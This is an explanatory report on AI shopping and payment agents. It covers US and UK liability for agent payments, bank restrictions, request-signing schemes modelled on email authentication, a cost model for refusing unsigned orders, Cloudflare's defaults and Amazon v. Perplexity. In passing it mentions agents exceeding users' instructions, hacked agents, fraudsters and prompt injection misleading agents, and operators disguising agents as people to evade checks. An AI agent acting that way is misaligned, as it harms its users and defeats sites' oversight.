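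The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which covers debit cards and many bank transfers, limits consumers' liability for unauthorized payments. The limit generally does not apply to payments by someone whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. A court might treat an agent with Rosa's debit-card details the same way, even if it exceeded her instructions. But the law was written for people, and CBA, a trade group for US consumer banks, considers it uncertain how the law applies to agents.

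The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that major US banks are changing their terms to make customers fully liable for mistaken transfers by AI assistants. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that this liability extends to transfers by hacked agents. Consumers can't sign away the protections of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, so the new terms should matter mainly where the act doesn't clearly apply. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies were unfair.

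*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. The banks have a commercial motive too, since agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest.

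### Who bears the loss in Britain

In Britain, customers normally bear the loss from payments they authorized, according to a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service. Since October 2024, an exception has covered many people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving payment firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The exception does not cover card payments, according to the ombudsman's decision. If a fraudster tricks an agent, the user's chance of a refund could therefore depend on whether the agent paid by bank transfer or by card.

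A customer who paid by credit card may also have a claim against the card company, which generally shares the seller's liability for false statements if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. It is less clear whether a false statement counts if only the customer's agent read it.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* argues that regulation has not caught up with fraudsters who deceive the agent instead of its user. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published guidance on agents in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms whose agents start payments or move money must work out which of those activities need FCA authorization. This requirement may keep some unsuitable operators out of the market, but it does not settle who pays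 for a particular mistake.

Freshfields warns that if Britain extended the equal split to agents' payments, payment firms could face large losses because agents can pay quickly and on a large scale. It suggests that the firms agree in advance to share losses with agent developers. Such contracts would divide the cost among the companies, but Rosa's refund would still depend on whether the law treated her agent's purchase as her own.

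## The cases compared: could unsigned agent actions be refused by default?

Payment schemes and companies that register the agents they deal with can refuse unsigned requests. An ordinary website would find this much harder, because its human visitors do not sign their requests either, and an unsigned agent can pass for one of them. Mailbox providers and software platforms did not have that problem, and they had more power over the people who had to sign than an ordinary website has.

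### Four systems compared

| | Email | Code signing | Agent web requests | Agent payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The sending domain or its mailing service | The publisher, or a platform such as Mozilla | The agent's operator | The user's device or the operator, plus the agent |
| Who verifies | The recipient's mail provider | The operating system, browser or registry | The website or a company that filters its traffic | The shop and the payment companies |
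| Who gains | Recipients and impersonated companies | Users and well-known publishers | Sites, and operators that sites want to admit | Users with spending limits, and shops in a dispute |
| What happens to the unsigned | Big providers slow or refuse it, while others often deliver it | Windows usually warns, while Macs and Firefox block | Most sites treat it like any other visit | It goes through the ordinary checkout |
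| Who can compel | Google, Yahoo and Microsoft | Apple, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft | Nobody across the whole web | Card networks, within their own programs |
| How keys are revoked | The domain owner removes the key from DNS | A certificate authority revokes the certificate | The operator removes the key from its directory | Mandates expire, and a network can drop an agent from its register |
| What breaks | Mailing lists and forgotten senders | Honest programs whose certificate expires or is revoked | Requests that a server alters on the way | Orders from users without a suitable credential |

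Email senders and software developers had to sign because a few companies controlled access to the people they wanted to reach. An agent operator, however, deals with thousands of separate shops, and most of them want the sale. A shop that refuses unsigned agents may lose the order to a competitor.

Agent operators have a more direct reason to sign than email administrators had, since an email authentication record mainly protects other companies' users. A signed agent may get into sites that would otherwise block it as a bot. But the signature also makes the agent easier to recognize and refuse, and some site owners don't want agents at all.

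### When refusing the unsigned pays

A simple model shows how many operators would have to sign before a shop could afford to refuse the rest. Its figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a shop receives N honest agent orders and operators sign a share s of them. It also receives F fraudulent orders, all unsigned. Each fraud costs the shop H, and each honest order it refuses costs L in lost profit. Refusing unsigned orders pays when

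```
F × H  >  N(1 − s) × L
```

or, rearranged, when

```
s  >  1 − (F × H) / (N × L)
```

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 honest orders (N) and 10 fraudulent ones (F), loses $100 on each fraudulent order (H) and earns $5 on each honest one (L). Refusing unsigned orders prevents $1,000 of fraud if no fraudster signs. If no honest operator signs either, the rule costs the shop $5,000 in lost profit, so the shop does better by accepting everything. The rule breaks even when operators sign 80% of honest orders. If half the fraudsters sign, it prevents only $500 of fraud, and the break-even share rises to 90%.

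| Honest orders signed | Profit lost | Net result, no fraudster signs | Net result, half the fraudsters sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,500 | −$1,500 | −$2,000 |
| 80% | $1,000 | $0 | −$500 |
| 90% | $500 | +$500 | $0 |
| 99% | $50 | +$950 | +$450 |

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. With 100 fraudulent orders instead of 10, refusing all unsigned agents would be worthwhile even if no honest operator signed. This may be why some sites with a lot of automated abuse already block every bot they can detect.

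The model also helps explain why mailbox providers waited so long to require authentication for delivery. In Google's early figures, 76.9% of messages reaching Gmail had DKIM signatures and 89.1% came from servers that passed SPF. At the shop's costs, a rule that required DKIM would have lost money, and a rule that accepted SPF would have saved money only until about half the fraudsters authenticated their mail too. Gmail's costs were surely different from the shop's. A provider also has reason to wait longer than the total costs would justify, because it hears the complaints about lost mail while its users bear most of the losses from fraud.

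Refusing unsigned orders pushes operators to sign, so the share of signed orders can rise. Google eased senders into its rules by returning temporary errors first. A shop could likewise ask the user to confirm an unsigned order instead of refusing it. Suppose some users give up when asked, costing the shop an average of $0.50 per honest unsigned order. If no operator signs, the shop loses $500. Asking for confirmation saves $1,000 if it stops every fraud, and the shop breaks even if it stops half of them. A shop could therefore start asking for confirmation long before it could afford to refuse unsigned orders.

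### An unsigned agent can pass as a person

The model assumes the shop knows which orders come from agents. A mail provider doesn't need to know whether a person or a program wrote a message, because it applies the same checks to both.

Suppose the same shop also receives M orders from people, and its detection software mistakes a share e of them for unsigned agents. The rule then pays only when

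```
F × H  >  N(1 − s) × L  +  e × M × L
```

Suppose M is 10,000 and every honest agent signs. The shop still loses money if it misclassifies more than 2% of its human customers (1,000 ÷ 50,000). At the error rates of 7% to 15% in the University of Bamberg study, it would lose $3,500 to $7,500 in profit to prevent at most $1,000 of fraud. Better software could bring the error rate below 2%, but the threshold also falls as the number of human customers grows relative to the number of frauds.

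A strict rule would also give operators a reason to disguise their agents. Dickson, Rodriguez and Trinidad (2026), in *The Domain Is the Root of Trust*, warn that some may evade checks by making their agents impersonate people or more popular agents. Bulk emailers, by contrast, cannot avoid Gmail's rules by disguising their newsletters as something other than email.

Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, accepts that a site cannot force a program to sign and tries to reward signing instead. The site publishes a file that sets terms for each part of the site. For example, it might let unsigned visitors read its articles but require a signature for its premium pages. An agent that signs can use its user's subscription, pay for a page or get a signed receipt. In a test on one processor, the checks added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request, so speed is unlikely to deter sites.

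Fern & Pine, the shop in the earlier examples, could not require signatures at its ordinary checkout, because human customers use it too. But it could open a second checkout for signed agents and give honest operators a reason to use it, such as fewer fraud checks. Fraudsters could keep using the ordinary checkout, where the shop would still have to catch them by other means.

### Cloudflare's blocking defaults

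Cloudflare can put more pressure on operators than almost any single shop, because it filters traffic for so many sites. Cloudflare (2026) announced new defaults for domains that join its service from September 15, 2026. On pages that carry ads, the defaults block agents that act for a person and bots that collect training data, but allow search crawlers. Cloudflare reasons that owners put ads on pages they want people to see. Owners can choose other settings.

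These defaults depend on what a bot does, regardless of whether it signs its requests. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, the agent setting covers both chatbots that fetch a page and agents that control a browser, and it blocks verified bots as well as some unverified ones. Signing can therefore work against an agent, even though Cloudflare says it wants "being honest about what you do" to earn more access. Suppose Errandly's shopping agent wants to read a review of coffee grinders on a new site with ads. If it signs its request, Cloudflare can recognize and block it. If it uses an ordinary browser without identifying itself, it may get in.

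Elsewhere, bot operators have more reason to get verified, because Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default and lets verified bots in wherever the site allows their category. Checkout actions have their own category, and few shops put ads on their checkout pages, so the new defaults probably interfere more with an agent's research than with its purchases.

Cloudflare calls the threat of losing verified status across its network "a deterrent with teeth." The threat works only on operators that want to be verified, because an operator whose agents already pass for human users has no status to lose.

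### Card networks, fees and liability

Card networks control a way to pay, which every shopping agent eventually needs. Visa and Mastercard already register agents, but so far Visa has presented registration mainly as a service to shops. In a statement published by Cloudflare (2025), Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, said merchants should not have to choose between blocking bots and serving real customers.

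A network could apply more pressure by changing who pays for fraud. In October 2015, US card networks began to hold shops that could not read chip cards liable for many losses from counterfeit cards, though these shops could still accept the magnetic stripe. Networks could do the same with agents' orders. Suppose 1% of a shop's $100 agent orders are fraudulent and the shop bears the loss. If the bank bore that loss for orders with a valid mandate, the shop would save an average of $1 on each one and have a reason to prefer them. A network could add to this incentive by charging a lower fee on such orders.

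This would avoid the hard choice in the refusal model, because shops could keep accepting unsigned orders while waiting for more operators to sign. But the network would still have to detect orders that agents placed through the ordinary checkout. Shops might also respond to the extra liability by blocking every agent they could detect, including honest ones that had not yet registered.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

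Amazon has tried to keep agents out through the courts. In March 2026 it won an injunction barring the assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, from operating inside Amazon customers' accounts. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and requests Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The court held that this exchange did not by itself amount to accessing Amazon's servers. It considered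 the user to be the one accessing Amazon and the assistant to be a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

The ruling may not protect every agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. Many agents run on their operators' servers, which contact the shop directly. A court might decide that the operator of such an agent is the one accessing the site.

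Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Amazon then turned to contract law. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21, a day after it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, from its store, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

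The appeals court had limited Amazon's use of hacking law, but Amazon could still set terms for its site and block agents by technical means. A signature might not settle its dispute over Muse. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, which a signature would fix. But a signature would not address Amazon's other two complaints, that Muse appeared to store customers' passwords (Meta says the agent cannot see them) and that agents bypass Amazon's personalized shopping pages.

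Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a store's decision about whether to take part. Signed requests from Muse would make that decision easier for Amazon to enforce, so Meta has little reason to sign them. Muse also spread despite being shut out of Amazon, and two months later it was one of the three agents that placed most of the agent orders on Forter's network. If Amazon won in court on contract grounds, other retailers could make a stronger threat to sue, but each would still have to detect the agents and decide whether to go to court.

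### Governments and agent identity

In February 2026 NIST, the US agency that develops technical standards, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. NIST can help companies agree on a common design, but private companies are generally free to ignore its standards. Dickson and colleagues recommend that companies apply NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and the IETF's work on identifying running software to agents. That means giving each agent credentials that expire quickly, rather than a long-lived password, and checking the agent while it runs.

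A government has more direct power over its own websites and purchases. It could refuse tax returns filed by unsigned agents, or buy only agents that sign. The closest precedent is the US email directive of 2017, which bound federal agencies but not private companies. A government site would have the same detection problem as a shop, but its mistakes would do more harm because a citizen can't choose another tax authority.

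### A DMARC policy for agents

DigiCert, a certificate authority that also sells DNS services, proposes to adapt DMARC for agents. Dickson and colleagues, who work for the research firm IDC, describe the design. Under it, Errandly would publish a record at _agentpolicy.errandly.example that listed its agents, the authority that certified them, the actions they could take and the domains they could visit. Suppose one of its agents then tries to connect to another company's systems:

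1. The agent presents a credential to the company's gateway, a server that controls access to the company's tools and data.
2. The gateway looks up Errandly's record in DNS.
3. It checks that DigiCert signed the credential, that the record allows the requested actions, and that the agent's digital "passport" is valid and has not expired.
4. If every check succeeds, the gateway lets the agent use the approved tools. Otherwise it ends the session.

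If the agent later tries to reach a domain not on the list, the DNS service blocks the lookup and the gateway ends the session. This could limit the damage from prompt injection, since an agent tricked into sending data to an attacker's domain could not look up the address. It would not help if the attacker had planted the injected text on a site the agent was allowed to use.

The comparison with DMARC is only partly right. A domain owner can adopt DMARC without anyone's approval, but DigiCert's gateway accepts only credentials signed by DigiCert. DMARC also leaves the final decision to the receiver, while DigiCert's design has the gateway end the session. Dickson and colleagues exaggerate when they write that DMARC "solved" domain impersonation, since most popular domains still do not enforce it.

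The warnings about the design resemble the problems with email records. A company may forget to update its record when it adds an agent, just as Fern & Pine forgot its booking system. A record that permits too much defeats the purpose of the check, as does an SPF record that approves thousands of shared servers.

Companies that sell DMARC services have a commercial interest in this analogy. Alexander Garcia-Tobar, who founded one of them, Valimail, and advises DigiCert, co-wrote *Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise* (Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar, 2026). Even so, the paper concludes that DMARC alone would not be enough for agents and recommends that companies combine it with continuous monitoring of each agent's behavior and limits on its permissions.

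Distrusting agents by default is much more practical at a company's gateway than at a public shop, which has to serve customers it has never met. A company that works with 40 known agents can list them, test them and refuse all others, and its human employees do not use the same gateway.

### A key registry and hardware identities

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites stop blocking agents by default. It argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, "no more, no less." Each request would name the agent, the kind of user behind it and its purpose, and the operator would sign the agent's identity. Sites would look up the operator's key in a public registry, limit how fast the agent could make requests, and block it only if it behaved maliciously.

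The paper compares this signature to DKIM, but DKIM has no central registry that could turn a sender away. A registry would make operators easier to find, but somebody would have to decide who could join. As Chowdhury points out, a signature also wouldn't guarantee that the declared purpose is true. A site could punish an operator it later caught lying, but the operator would already have the content.

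In the draft *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification*, Drake (2026) tries to make new identities expensive. An AI agent that sends email would sign each message with a key held in a security chip. The chip's manufacturer certifies the key, and nobody can copy it out of the chip. An organization that issued identities could not give two of them to the same chip, so a spammer who wanted 1,000 identities from one issuer would need 1,000 devices. Drake estimates that each device would cost $20 to $2,000, which puts the total at $20,000 to $2 million, more than the spammer would pay to register 1,000 domains.

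This cost, like the price of a domain, would deter mass spam more than targeted fraud, since a single fake invoice can bring in more than a chip costs. Agents on rented cloud servers often have only a virtual chip, which a hosting company can create at will, so the draft gives them a lower level of trust. Agents with no chip could still take part at the lowest level and build a reputation.

Drake does not intend the system for people, because a permanent hardware identity would let receivers track them across all their messages. The draft therefore advises receivers not to penalize senders who behave like people, for example by writing a few varied messages. But an AI agent can do that too, so a fraudster might avoid the system by sending fewer messages and imitating a person. The draft lists Drake's own company, 1id.com, as an issuer of identities. It was due to expire in September 2026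 unless Drake renewed it.

### Gatekeepers, privacy and self-run agents

Under all these proposals, some company or institution decides which signatures to trust. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures for automated traffic but objects to Cloudflare's control over its list of approved agents. Operators have to apply for approval and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes an agent from the list if it stops sending traffic.

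Someone who runs an open-source agent at home for a few purchases a month could register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. But her agent might never make enough requests to qualify for the list, and most shops would have no record of its conduct. Google's email rules are less strict for small senders, but a minimum volume favors the largest operators.

Signing would also let shops track her, because she is her domain's only user, while a request signed by Errandly could come from any of its customers. Cloudflare concedes that its system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable." It suggests techniques that would let a site limit how many requests a visitor makes without learning who the visitor is.

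Several civil liberties groups opposed Amazon's attempt to use hacking law against agents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to read the law narrowly, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court said the injunction would impair consumer choice. The ruling helps people whose agents run on their own computers, but it does not require any shop to serve them.

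The refusal model includes only the shop's profit, so it omits these people's losses. If operators sign 95% of honest orders, the shop refuses 50 honest orders, loses $250 and prevents $1,000 of fraud, so the rule is clearly worthwhile for the shop. But if most of those 50 orders come from self-run agents, and other shops make the same calculation, almost no shop will sell to the agents of these same few users.

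A shop could instead let unknown agents place small orders after the user confirms them, much as Google's Android rules let hobbyists share unregistered apps with a limited number of devices. Fraudsters could use the exception too, but if the shop capped such orders at $20 and all ten fraudsters got through, it would lose at most about $200, less than the $250 in profit it would lose by refusing the 50 honest orders. Fraudsters could erase that advantage by placing many small orders, so the shop would also need to limit how often each card or delivery address could use the exception.
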